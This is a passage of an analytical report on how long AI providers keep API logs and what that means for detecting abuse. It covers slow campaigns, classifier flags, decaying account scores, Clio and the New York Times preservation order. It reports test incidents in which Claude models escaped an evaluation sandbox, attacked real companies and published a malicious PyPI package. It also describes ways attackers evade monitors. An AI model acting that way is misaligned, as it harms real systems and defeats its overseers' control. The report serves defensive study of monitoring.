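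Checking less often takes far less computation. If the monitor rereads the history after every fifty requests, it reads 50 + 100 + 150 + 200 + 250 + 300, or 1,050 requests, only 3.5 times as many as the simple monitor. But up to 49 requests can arrive before the next check. A fast automated attack, at two requests a second, would send that many in about 25 seconds, while a person typing questions into a chatbot could take a week.

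Grouping similar requests first, as Brown and colleagues did, also keeps the cost down. Another option is to replace old exchanges with short summaries, but the monitor would then miss any omitted detail that later turned out to matter.

### Whether hours or days would be enough

In August 2026, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that anomalous activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour". The Stack reported the comment in an article on Anthropic's plan to let customers store the monitored data themselves. Douglas was explaining why a monitor should look across requests, and he didn't claim that a few days would always be enough. But most of the published cases fit his description, and a period of hours or days is much shorter than thirty days.

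The cases can be compared with a thirty-day log and a hypothetical seven-day one. The comparison assumes that the provider logs all the traffic and doesn't place a hold:

| Case | Known dates or duration | With a 30-day log | With a 7-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 rewordings, one a second | 5 minutes (calculated) | All of it | All of it |
| Cloud takeover, 2026 | About 3 hours | All of it | All of it |
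| Theft of login tokens, 2026 | About 34 hours | All of it | All of it |
| GTG-1002 | Detected mid-September 2025, then a ten-day investigation | Probably all of it, even after ten days | Nothing from before detection, after ten days |
| Stolen AI key | Roughly 3 weeks | All of it, if discovered within about nine days of the end | The last third at most |
| GTG-2002 | 17 organisations in a month, possibly more before | The last month at most | The last week at most |
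| Storm-2139 | Discovered in late July 2024, start unknown | Back to late June | Back to mid-July |
| Model copying | No dates published | Unknown share, but enough to notice | Unknown share, but probably enough to notice |

A provider could have noticed nearly all of these cases with seven days of traffic, if its monitor could recognise the pattern. Even the extortionist, who may have been active for months, was attacking about four organisations a week.

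The seven-day log does much worse once an investigation begins. Anthropic investigated GTG-1002 for ten days, and by the end a seven-day log would have lost everything the group sent before Anthropic detected it. A hold could have preserved the logs of accounts Anthropic already knew about, but Anthropic was still finding and banning accounts during the investigation. If it had identified another account on the tenth day, a seven-day log would have shown only what that account had done since the third.

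The better argument for keeping logs for thirty days is therefore that investigations take time. An automated monitor may need only a few days of traffic to detect an attack, but investigators need enough to trace it back to its start and find the other accounts involved. In most of the cases with known dates, thirty days would have left them one to four weeks to do this.

This argument depends on the provider noticing quickly. The published cases are also a biased sample, because companies can describe only the campaigns they found. A monitor that works on thirty days of traffic will tend to find campaigns that show up within thirty days, so their durations don't show how many slower campaigns it missed.

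In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic calls its thirty-day retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". The espionage case is good evidence that Anthropic needed to look across requests, but it doesn't show that fourteen days of logs would have failed to detect the attack, or that thirty days of logs prevented an attack.

The number of banned accounts doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or roughly seventy a month. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations. The total doesn't show how many sent one blatantly harmful request and how many looked innocent until an investigator connected them to a campaign.

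Anthropic could test the claim on cases it has already solved, if it still has the traffic. It could run its monitors on the last day, the last seven days and the last thirty days of an attacker's requests, and record when the monitors raised an alert for each period and how many innocent accounts they flagged. It could also publish the age of the oldest log entry that investigators needed in each case, without revealing anything about customers or detection methods.

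## Threats that are missed or cannot be reconstructed after deletion

Deleting logs after thirty days makes slow campaigns harder to notice. It also causes problems when victims discover harm late, when investigators learn only later what to search for, and when an account or a model changes gradually.

### How long the known campaigns ran

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people they have banned, including some who ran influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. The reports rarely say when an account was first and last active, but they give other dates that sometimes show the minimum time it was in use. Most of the dated cases come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and from the September 2026 report in which Anthropic described the ShinyHunters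 thefts.

| Operation | Source | Published dates | Length of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank promoted from Russia | OpenAI | Website from February 2025; sampled articles from September 2025 to May 2026; report on the ban in August 2026 | Unknown |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | OpenAI | Request for a plan in mid-October 2025; status report at the end of October | At least two weeks |
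| Comments defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | OpenAI | Edited article on 26 October 2025; comments under a post of 3 November | At least eight days |
| About 70 fake news sites run by LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Anthropic | Domains from mid-2025; near-identical articles on 11 September 2025; ban in December 2025 or later | Probably at least eleven weeks |
| Fake political news in Bangladesh | Anthropic | None | Unknown |
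| Pro-Russian radio material in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | None, but the operator worked daily | Unknown |

The Burke Institute's website was eighteen months old when OpenAI reported the ban, but its articles didn't come from OpenAI's models. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site, and the site's age doesn't establish whether they did this for eighteen months or three weeks.

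The estimate for LKM assumes that Claude wrote the September articles and that the account stayed in use until the ban. The campaign was long, but it published at least 8,913 articles in about twenty languages. Even if the operators had spread them evenly over a year, any thirty days would have included more than 700. A thirty-day log would have lost the beginning of the campaign but still held ample evidence of it.

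In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A program used the API to request fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which makes about 100 batches, or three or four per account if the person used the accounts equally. That is very little data for a system that judges each account separately. The batches' identical format would have made the accounts easier to connect.

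The closest example of slow activity is the ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked for help polishing a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user also had ChatGPT edit periodic reports on the harassment of Chinese dissidents, some of it dating from 2023. According to those reports, the teams did much of their AI work on Chinese models they ran themselves. The operations therefore went on for years, while the user mainly asked ChatGPT for occasional editing.

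OpenAI also found an X account that posted nine replies in January 2025 attacking a well-known Chinese dissident and a human-rights group. It then posted nothing for ten months, until it joined the campaign against Takaichi on 19 November. Investigators could connect the two bursts because the January posts were still online. A thirty-day log of an API account with the same pattern would never contain both bursts at once.

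Most of OpenAI's cases involve ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT normally keeps conversations until the user deletes them, so OpenAI's investigators may have been able to read much further back than they could in an API log. The cases are good evidence of how long people pursue these operations, but not of how well a thirty-day log reveals them.

### Employment fraud

Someone who gets a job under a false identity may use an AI model for as long as the job lasts. Anthropic (2025) reported that North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) also includes deceptive employment schemes among its ten cases.

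The best figure for how long these workers go unnoticed comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that investigates break-ins for the organisations affected. The North Korean workers in its 2025 investigations had been in their employers' networks for a median of 122 days before someone detected them, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Mandiant doesn't say how many of them used AI or for how long.

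The most revealing requests probably come at the start, when a fraudulent job applicant needs an invented work history and interview answers. Once hired, the fraudulent programmer needs help with the same code and emails as an honest one. Suppose the employer discovers the fraud after 122 days and tells the AI provider immediately. A thirty-day log would cover the last quarter of the employment and nothing from the application. Investigators would have a month of ordinary programming questions, which may not convince them that they have the right account.

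### Whether one suspicious request is enough

People who run a slow campaign still have to ask the model for what they need, and an inline classifier can catch a blatant request on arrival, however long the logs are kept. If they come back often, each month of traffic should look much like the last, so any thirty days of logs should be enough to notice them.

The published cases support this reply surprisingly well, because many of the operators were careless. The Chinese user described a covert campaign against a named politician. The person in Bangladesh named the program "fake_news_3.py". A worker in a Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. A single work report can also reveal plans for months of activity. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), operators had ChatGPT edit such reports, which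 covered building long-lasting social media accounts and avoiding the platforms' detection systems.

The arithmetic also supports the reply when the provider acts on a single flag. Suppose a campaign sends two harmful requests a month for a year, and the classifier has a 5% chance of flagging each one. The chance that it flags at least one of the 24 requests is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. That chance would be the same if all 24 arrived in one afternoon, since only the number of requests matters.

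However, providers often need more than one flag before they act. At OpenAI, as described earlier, a single flag may have no consequences. If the provider in this example waits for two flags within thirty days, and the requests arrive at even intervals, the chance of catching the campaign during the year falls from 71% to about 5%. The classifier also flags requests less often when they look ordinary. If it flags only one in 200, the chance of even one flag in the year is 11%.

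An attacker's frequent return doesn't help investigators much if each account shows only a fraction of the attacker's traffic. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys, so the requests mixed with those of the keys' real owners, and each owner's account may have shown only a modest change. Anthropic found 42 targets, and the hacktivist had broken into at least 14 of them.

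The reply therefore applies best to regular work with recognisable content, such as the fake news sites or the daily radio material. It applies least well to employment fraud, where most requests are probably ordinary, and to people who use the provider's model for only a small part of the work.

### Harm discovered after the logs expire

A thirty-day log looks adequate for investigating a typical intrusion. The median dwell time in intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. If an intruder used an AI model from the first day and the victim noticed after 14, investigators would still have 16 days before the provider deleted the earliest requests.

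The longer cases are very different:

| Type of intrusion | Dwell time | Share within a 30-day log | Share within a 90-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| All investigations (median) | 14 days | 100% | 100% |
| Espionage (median) | 122 days | 25% | 74% |
| North Korean IT workers (median) | 122 days | 25% | 74% |
| Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor (average) | 393 days | 8% | 23% |

The shares assume that the intruder used the model throughout and that the victim alerted the provider on the day of discovery. A backdoor is hidden software that lets an intruder return. The BRICKSTORM figure is an average, which a few very long cases can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the medians.

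Compared with 2024, Mandiant found slightly fewer intrusions within a week, and more intrusions lasted between a week and six months. It thinks the increase in long cases probably reflects the number of espionage and North Korean worker incidents. Some intruders stayed for more than a year. The overall median does not show how common these long cases are. For example, if espionage and North Korean workers together made up a fifth of all investigations, at least a tenth of all intrusions would have lasted 122 days or more.

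Even when the median intrusion is discovered within thirty days, a thirty-day log can miss most of the time that intruders spend in victims' networks. Suppose ten victims discover intrusions after 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 15, 25, 60, 122 and 393 days. The median is 14 days, as in Mandiant's data, and the log covers seven of the ten intrusions completely. But it covers only 157 of the 642 days that the intruders spent in the networks, or 24%. The missing days all come from the three longest intrusions, in which the intruders had the most time to do harm.

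These figures cover intrusions in general, not specifically those carried out with AI. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, and it attributes the vast majority of breaches to human mistakes and organisational weaknesses. Dwell time therefore shows roughly how long intrusions go unnoticed, but not how long intruders use a model.

It may even be too low for AI requests. Mandiant says attackers gain most from AI early on, when they study targets, write deceptive messages and develop malware. Much of this happens before they enter the network, so the requests can be older than the intrusion. If someone used a model only to write the first deceptive email and the victim noticed the intrusion after 122 days, a thirty-day log would contain none of the evidence rather than a quarter of it.

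How soon a victim discovers an attack also depends on what the attacker wants. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers, who wanted to be paid. Spies have no reason to announce themselves, so a thirty-day log is more likely to help after an extortion attempt than after espionage, even if both attackers used the same model in the same way.

When a victim discovers an attack, the AI provider doesn't automatically find out. In 2025, 52% of organisations first found the evidence themselves, 34% heard from an outside party and the rest heard from the attacker. Someone then has to realise that an AI model was involved and work out which provider supplied it. This is easier with malware such as PROMPTFLUX than with an ordinary phishing email, which contains no trace of the provider. PROMPTFLUX queries a language model while it runs, so its code may contain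 a key or an address that identifies the provider.

Operators sometimes cause the delay by preparing material well ahead. The person in Bangladesh had software that scheduled YouTube videos at least a month in advance. Even if a viewer reported a video on the day it appeared, the prompt that produced it could already have been deleted. By August 2026, Anthropic had stopped an operator in Kenya who was preparing fake grassroots posts for the country's 2027 election. If investigators had waited for a complaint about the posts during the campaign, the original requests would have been gone for months.

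Software vulnerabilities can go unused for even longer. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search security products for unknown vulnerabilities and kept a private collection of working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such vulnerabilities. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible findings in a month. If the group had first used one of these exploits a year after developing it, the victim's investigators could no longer have requested the thirty-day log of that work.

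Outside tips can still help while an operation is active. Anthropic first identified the radio operation through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. OpenAI started looking at another Russian operation, which placed articles in African media, after a lead from Meta. In both cases, the provider could search for the operator's current activity and didn't need a complete history to justify a ban.

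Mandiant warns that organisations with 90 days of logs often can't tell how an intruder using BRICKSTORM got in. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, advises them to keep logs from network devices and administrative systems for well over 90 days. An AI provider that kept logs long enough to cover an average BRICKSTORM intrusion would hold more than a year of everyone's prompts, including patients' details and companies' source code. The victim's own long-term network logs might show when a computer contacted an AI service, though not what it sent.

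### Searching old records with new knowledge

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own past tests. It found three, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

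Anthropic reread transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, which test what its models can do. These transcripts were not customer API logs, and the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data.

In these tests, Claude had to break into a computer on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text, an exercise called capture the flag. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, had left the model connected without either company noticing.

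Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified all three incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, had led to break-ins.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same organisation. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package while it was available for about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's stolen credentials to get further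 into its systems. In the last run, an internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest incidents date from April. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after thirty days, all those from April would have been gone by 30 May, nearly eight weeks before the review. On 24 July, the reviewers could have read nothing from before 24 June. The victims wouldn't have prompted an earlier search either, since the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions.

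The text of the transcripts mattered as well as their age. In the PyPI run, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. A record of request times and token counts would not have included this reasoning. Anthropic was also discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would have access to all the transcripts, so the review also depends on their having been kept.

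But better monitoring in April might have made the July search unnecessary, so the incidents are not a simple argument for keeping records longer. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the evaluations in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The old transcripts were valuable because everyone had relied on a mistaken assumption that nobody knew to check until another company had a similar accident.

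Customer traffic raises the same difficulty, with much greater harm to privacy. After disrupting the radio operation, Anthropic built automated detections based on the operator's behavior. In a Malaysian case, it used information from one account to map the whole operation. Investigators can search all future traffic for a new pattern like this, but they can search past traffic only if it is still in the log. The same limit applies to an improved classifier.

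Suppose Houze's attacker asks about a company's software in May, and the company's investigators publish an account of the break-in in October. An AI provider that reads the account learns which product, technique and unusual file name to search for. But nobody flagged the question or placed a hold on it in May, so the log was deleted after thirty days. The October search finds nothing, and the provider can't tell from that whether the attacker used its service.

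A written finding can last much longer than the logs. The Chinese user who reported on "cyber special operations" mentioned a website called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". OpenAI recognised the phrase from the logo of a site it had exposed in May 2024, about a year and a half earlier. It made the connection using a public website and its own earlier work, and didn't need the prompts from 2024. This was possible only because someone had understood the site's significance at the time.

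Banned operators also come back. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. If an operator returns after more than thirty days, the provider can no longer compare the new prompts with the earlier ones in its ordinary log, although it may have kept flagged content for longer.

Deleting logs can also prevent a provider from clearing an innocent customer. Suppose a provider discovers in September that a classifier has been mistaking a common software-testing tool for malware since the spring. It can correct the classifier, but it can't check which of the customers it warned in April were simply testing their own products, because the traffic has been deleted.

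### Changes too slow to see in one month

A log can also provide a baseline, a record of normal behaviour with which to compare current behaviour. Kutscher recommends detection systems that flag departures from an established baseline. With a rolling thirty-day log, the baseline moves forward every day, so if behaviour changes slowly enough, the baseline changes with it.

Suppose a software company's account sends 3,000 requests a month. In the first month, 60 of them are about weaknesses in other companies' systems, and that number grows by 10% a month, reaching 188 by month 13. The company may have started a legitimate security business, or someone may be misusing the account. Either way, the provider would want to know that the number had tripled.

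If the requests arrive independently, the difference between two counts typically varies by about the square root of their sum. This gives a rough test of whether a change is more than chance:

| Comparison | Earlier count | Later count | Difference | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of month 1 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| Two halves of month 13 | 91.9 | 96.4 | 4.5 | 13.7 |
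| Month 1 and month 3 | 60.0 | 72.6 | 12.6 | 11.5 |
| Month 1 and month 13 | 60.0 | 188.3 | 128.3 | 15.8 |

The counts are averages, so they needn't be whole numbers. Within any month, the growth is much smaller than the random variation, so the counts look flat. Ninety days of logs wouldn't reliably show the growth either, because the difference between the first and third months is still about as large as chance could produce. The increase since the first month doesn't exceed three times the random variation until month seven, and it is unmistakable after a year.

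An alert for sudden increases would be unlikely to catch this account. Its count grows by an average of only 10% a month, while such an alert might require a 50% increase over the previous month.

The provider could have seen the rise from monthly counts alone, but only if it had chosen the category to count before the change began. If an investigator realises in month 13 that questions about one kind of industrial equipment matter, nobody can count the ones from month 1.

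This loss is harder to demonstrate than the others. The example is only a calculation, and none of the cases OpenAI and Anthropic describe clearly shows an account drifting from ordinary use into abuse over many months. Such cases may be rare, or the providers may be unable to detect them.

A deployed model's behaviour can also drift. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay the same within one version, but the developer may change its instructions, tools and safeguards, and users may give it different work. Suppose a coding agent asks permission before 95% of its file deletions in January, and that share falls by half a percentage point a month. By the following January, it is 89%, so the share of deletions made without asking has more than doubled, from 5% to 11%. Someone with only the latest thirty days of logs would see a change of half a point at most.

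A developer can keep a baseline for a model more easily than for a customer. It can save a fixed set of test prompts, run them every month and compare the results, without retaining anyone's data. It can also run the tests on an old version of the model, if it still has one. But the tests cover only situations that someone thought to include. Anthropic's evaluators had told Claude that it had no internet access, so they weren't set up to measure what it would do when it discovered that it did.

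The saved transcripts allowed Anthropic to make that comparison afterwards. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognised that it had reached real systems but continued its attack. Mythos 5 suspected that it had reached real systems but dismissed the suspicion, and the newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but warns that three separate incidents aren't a controlled experiment and that it needs more tests to be confident.

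## What providers still hold after the logs are deleted

After a provider deletes a prompt from its thirty-day log, it may still have a record of when the customer sent the prompt, how long it was and how a classifier scored it. If a classifier flagged the prompt before then, the provider may also have the text. These records can help the provider recognise a repeat offender years later, but they rarely help with abuse that nobody noticed at the time.

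### Flagged text and classifier scores

If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company keeps the prompts and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Its terms don't require a person to confirm the flag first. If a classifier mistook a hospital's question about a lethal dose for a threat, Anthropic could keep the question for two years while deleting the hospital's other traffic within thirty days. According to the September 2026 article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, the two-year limit also applies to flagged content from Claude Fable 5.

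No other provider in this table publishes periods as long as Anthropic's:

| Provider and date of terms | Flagged prompts and outputs | Classifier results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 8 June 2026 | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years for flagged chats |
| OpenAI, 23 Nov 2026 | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for law and harm | Same as the text |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI), 1 May 2026 | No figure | No figure |
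| Google, Gemini API, 28 Apr 2026 | 55 days | No figure |
| Google, Vertex AI, most models, Nov 2026 | Up to 90 days | No figure |

OpenAI stores classifier outputs in the same log as the prompts, so by default both are deleted together. A safety hold can keep them longer, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a maximum length for one.

Google doesn't list a longer retention period for flagged text, but an enforcement model that it trains on logged Gemini API data can outlast the log. The model might help Google recognise a similar prompt a year later, but an investigator couldn't use it to find out who sent the original.

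Microsoft documents a simple example of a derived record, which is computed from content but can be stored without that content. When a customer fine-tunes a model on Azure, Microsoft tests the new model for harmful responses and logs only whether the customer may deploy it. A "not deployable" entry therefore doesn't show which response caused the failure.

Anthropic also keeps data connected with customer feedback for five years. If an employee clicks the thumbs-down button on an answer, Anthropic may therefore keep that exchange well beyond thirty days. If the contract allows it, Anthropic may anonymise a customer's data for research or statistics and keep the anonymised version for longer.

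### Account and usage records

Providers also need records to run accounts and send bills. OpenAI calls these records system data, which include account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* lists the number of tokens in each prompt and response, IP addresses and "safety filter triggers" among the data it collects from paying customers. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and providers usually charge by the token.

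These documents don't say how long the providers keep such records. Providers probably keep billing records for years because they need them for tax and accounting, but they could delete the detailed counts for each request much sooner.

Token counts can reveal some attacks without any text. In a best-of-N attack, the counts might show 300 prompts of nearly the same length, 299 short responses and one long one. An investigator would have good reason to suspect that the model refused 299 times and then answered. The counts wouldn't reveal what it answered, and they wouldn't help detect Houze's attacker, whose two questions have ordinary lengths.

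OpenAI also counts a structured output schema as system data. The schema is a template listing the fields the model should fill in, such as "name" and "invoice number". A schema with fields for "victim", "stolen files" and "ransom" would be strong evidence of extortion. Because OpenAI doesn't class the schema as customer content, it may keep the schema even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

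Account records help most when a banned user returns. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety*, which concerns ChatGPT, that it may close a banned user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. To do that months later, it presumably needs to keep identifying details it can match, such as a payment method or phone number.

### Why long storage misses unrecognised abuse

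A two-year archive of flagged text contains only what the classifiers recognised, although it covers a period about 24 times as long as a thirty-day log. Suppose a campaign sends one harmful request a day for 180 days and the classifier flags exactly one in ten. On the last day, a provider with a thirty-day log can read the latest 30 requests. If it also keeps flagged text for two years, it can read another 15 from the first 150 days, which raises the readable share from 17% to 25%.

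Those 15 requests are a small percentage, but they come from throughout the campaign, so investigators can use them to estimate when it began and see whether its targets changed. If the victim doesn't discover the harm until 122 days after the campaign ends, the ordinary log no longer holds any of the campaign's requests, but the provider still has all 18 that were flagged. Keeping flagged requests for two years would also cover the average BRICKSTORM intrusion of 393 days.

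If the classifier doesn't recognise the technique and flags nothing, the provider can read thirty requests on the last day of the campaign and none a month later. Keeping flagged text for ten years instead of two would make no difference.

Searching the archive with a better classifier could find harmless prompts that the old classifier flagged by mistake, but not harmful ones it missed, because the provider has deleted them. Training a new classifier only on the archive could make the problem worse, since it would learn to look for the kinds of abuse that the old one already caught.

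Even a flagged exchange can be hard to interpret without the ordinary requests around it. A question about disabling security software might come from an administrator fixing a broken update, and the requests before it might make that clear. Many API requests include the earlier turns of the same conversation, which gives investigators some context, but they don't include the customer's other conversations.

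The archive is therefore most useful for detecting people who come back. If the person in Bangladesh who requested fixed batches of headlines and image prompts returned after a year, the provider could recognise the format from a few flagged batches.

### A score that outlasts the text

A provider can carry some memory past the retention window without keeping any prompts. Suppose it gives each account a score that starts at zero, gains 1 at every flag and halves every 90 days. If t days have passed since the last flag, the score after a new flag is:

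New score = old score × 2^(−t/90) + 1

The provider needs to store only the score and the date of the last flag. The score is like the CUSUM total described earlier, except that it decays with time instead of depending on how closely each day's data resemble abuse.

If an account is flagged once every T days, its score just after each flag approaches 1/(1 − 2^(−T/90)). This limit is about 13.5 for the slow campaign, which is flagged every ten days, and about 3.1 for an ordinary account flagged every fifty days.

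Suppose the provider investigates any account whose score reaches six. The slow campaign reaches six at its eighth flag, seventy days after its first. By then, a thirty-day log no longer contains the first four flags, but they still contribute to the score. The ordinary account never reaches six if its flags are evenly spaced.

Real flags arrive less evenly. If they arrive at random at the same average rates, the campaign's long-run average score is about 13.0, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the ordinary account's is 2.6, with a standard deviation of 1.1. A threshold of six is about three standard deviations above the ordinary average, so only a small share of innocent accounts would exceed it at any moment, though among a million accounts that could still be thousands.

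The score also decays over time. If the campaign stops when its score is 13.5, the score falls to about 6.7 after 90 days and below 1 after about eleven months, so an operator who waits a year before returning to the same account starts almost from scratch. With a longer half-life, the operator's score would stay high for longer, but old mistakes would also count against innocent customers for longer.

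This score is a hypothetical illustration, but providers do document some of its components. Anthropic keeps classifier scores for flagged chats, and Microsoft may act on recurring abuse even when it stores no text. When OpenAI's newer system for checking related interactions finds a risk, OpenAI receives a "narrowly defined signal" that identifies the type of activity.

Google documents another kind of derived record for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version of its newest model. Google may process that version's logs to create "anonymized shingles" and analyse usage patterns. Shingles are usually short, overlapping runs of words. The three-word shingles in "how to open a file" are "how to open", "to open a" and "open a file".

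Software can compare shingles to find near-copies. A twenty-word prompt has 18 three-word shingles. If an attacker changes one word in the middle, three of them change, so the two prompts share 15 of their 21 distinct shingles, or 71%, assuming no shingle repeats. The comparison could reveal a best-of-N attack spread across accounts even if the provider kept only scrambled versions of the shingles. It would probably miss someone who asked the same question in entirely different words. Google doesn't say how it makes its shingles or whether it keeps them after the thirty-day logs expire.

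### What a score cannot do

If the novelist's account reaches a score of six and the novelist appeals after the prompts are deleted, the reviewer can see only that a classifier flagged the prompts several times. The reviewer can't check whether those flags were correct, which is what the novelist disputes.

Anthropic's terms let it keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the score for up to seven. If it keeps both for the maximum time, neither Anthropic nor the customer can check the score against Anthropic's copy of the text during the final five years. The customer may still have its own copy, but a small company may not keep API logs that long.

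A provider also can't properly correct a score when the classifier turns out to be wrong. If the classifier had been mistaking a software-testing tool for malware, as in the earlier example, a provider that kept only a total of six couldn't tell how much to subtract. If it also stored the date, category and classifier version of every flag, it could remove all the malware flags from that version. But it would remove the correct ones too, and it still couldn't add flags for abuse that the classifier had missed.

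A privacy problem can remain after the text is deleted. A score attached to one developer's account, or to one end user's safety identifier, is information about a person's suspected behaviour. It may well be personal data under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers information relating to an identifiable person. Google's terms place safety filter triggers, IP addresses and billing history under its data-protection terms and privacy policy. A score for a large company's whole account is less likely to identify anyone.

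### Clio and aggregate patterns

Anthropic has also built Clio, a system that finds patterns across many conversations without showing analysts the conversations themselves (Tamkin, McCain, Handa et al., 2024). A Claude model first summarises features of each conversation, such as its topic, with instructions to leave out personal details. Clio groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups that are too small and arranges the rest into broader categories that analysts can browse.

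A provider could keep these descriptions and the size of each group long after deleting the conversations. If it did this every month, it could see, for example, that requests about a certain kind of industrial equipment had tripled in a year. Clio finds categories in the data, so nobody has to choose in advance what to count. However, a subject too rare to form a group in January would be missing from January's record.

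Aggregation removes most of what an investigator needs to pursue one attacker. The minimum group size protects individuals, but it also hides a technique that only one person uses. Aggregation would probably place Houze's attacker in two large groups, one about software weaknesses and one about remote access, alongside thousands of security professionals. An investigator could no longer tell that the same person had asked both questions, or in what order.

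Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated abuse, including a network of accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic removed the network, so it must have been able to trace the group of conversations back to the accounts. A provider that had kept only the group's description and size would have known about the spam but could not have identified the accounts to ban.

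### The New York Times preservation order

A court can also make a provider keep text that nobody has flagged. The New York Times and other news publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly because they believed people were using ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. They wanted OpenAI to preserve users' conversations as possible evidence.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. The publishers renewed their request in May, and on 13 May Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

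OpenAI preserved text prompts and outputs from its API, as well as from the consumer versions of ChatGPT. The publishers reasoned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be more likely to delete their chats. In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) argued that this made no sense for the API, because customers can't choose individual entries to delete from the thirty-day log. It also claimed the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved was irrelevant to their case.

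OpenAI says Wang declined to exempt the API at a hearing on 27 May. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be infringing copyright.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September, after 136 days. The two sides negotiated the terms, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York recorded on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts associated with nearly ninety listed web domains,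 many of them with names that suggest news sites.

An American business that sent an API prompt on 20 April 2025 could therefore have expected OpenAI to delete it by 20 May, but OpenAI kept it beyond October. This didn't break OpenAI's terms, which allowed longer retention when the law required it. But it meant that a court order in a lawsuit unrelated to the customer could override the thirty-day limit.

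The order left OpenAI with months of traffic but did little for abuse detection. According to OpenAI's statement on the case, the company stored the data separately, gave access only to a small legal and security team, and could use the data only to meet legal obligations. A campaign flagged once every ten days would have drawn about 14 flags while the order was in force, compared with three in a thirty-day window, but OpenAI's abuse investigators couldn't search the preserved text to find the rest of the campaign.

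As of October 2025, OpenAI said it wouldn't give this data to the publishers or the court "at this time". In a separate dispute, the publishers sought a sample of ChatGPT conversations, and Stein ruled in January 2026 that OpenAI had to hand over 20 million anonymised logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says Wang and the Times both pointed to Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in other litigation.

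The preservation order didn't affect API traffic sent under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI explained that it never stored those prompts and outputs, so it had nothing to preserve. The court had ordered OpenAI to stop deleting its logs but didn't require it to start logging ZDR traffic.

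## Compulsory retention and customer-held logs for the most capable models

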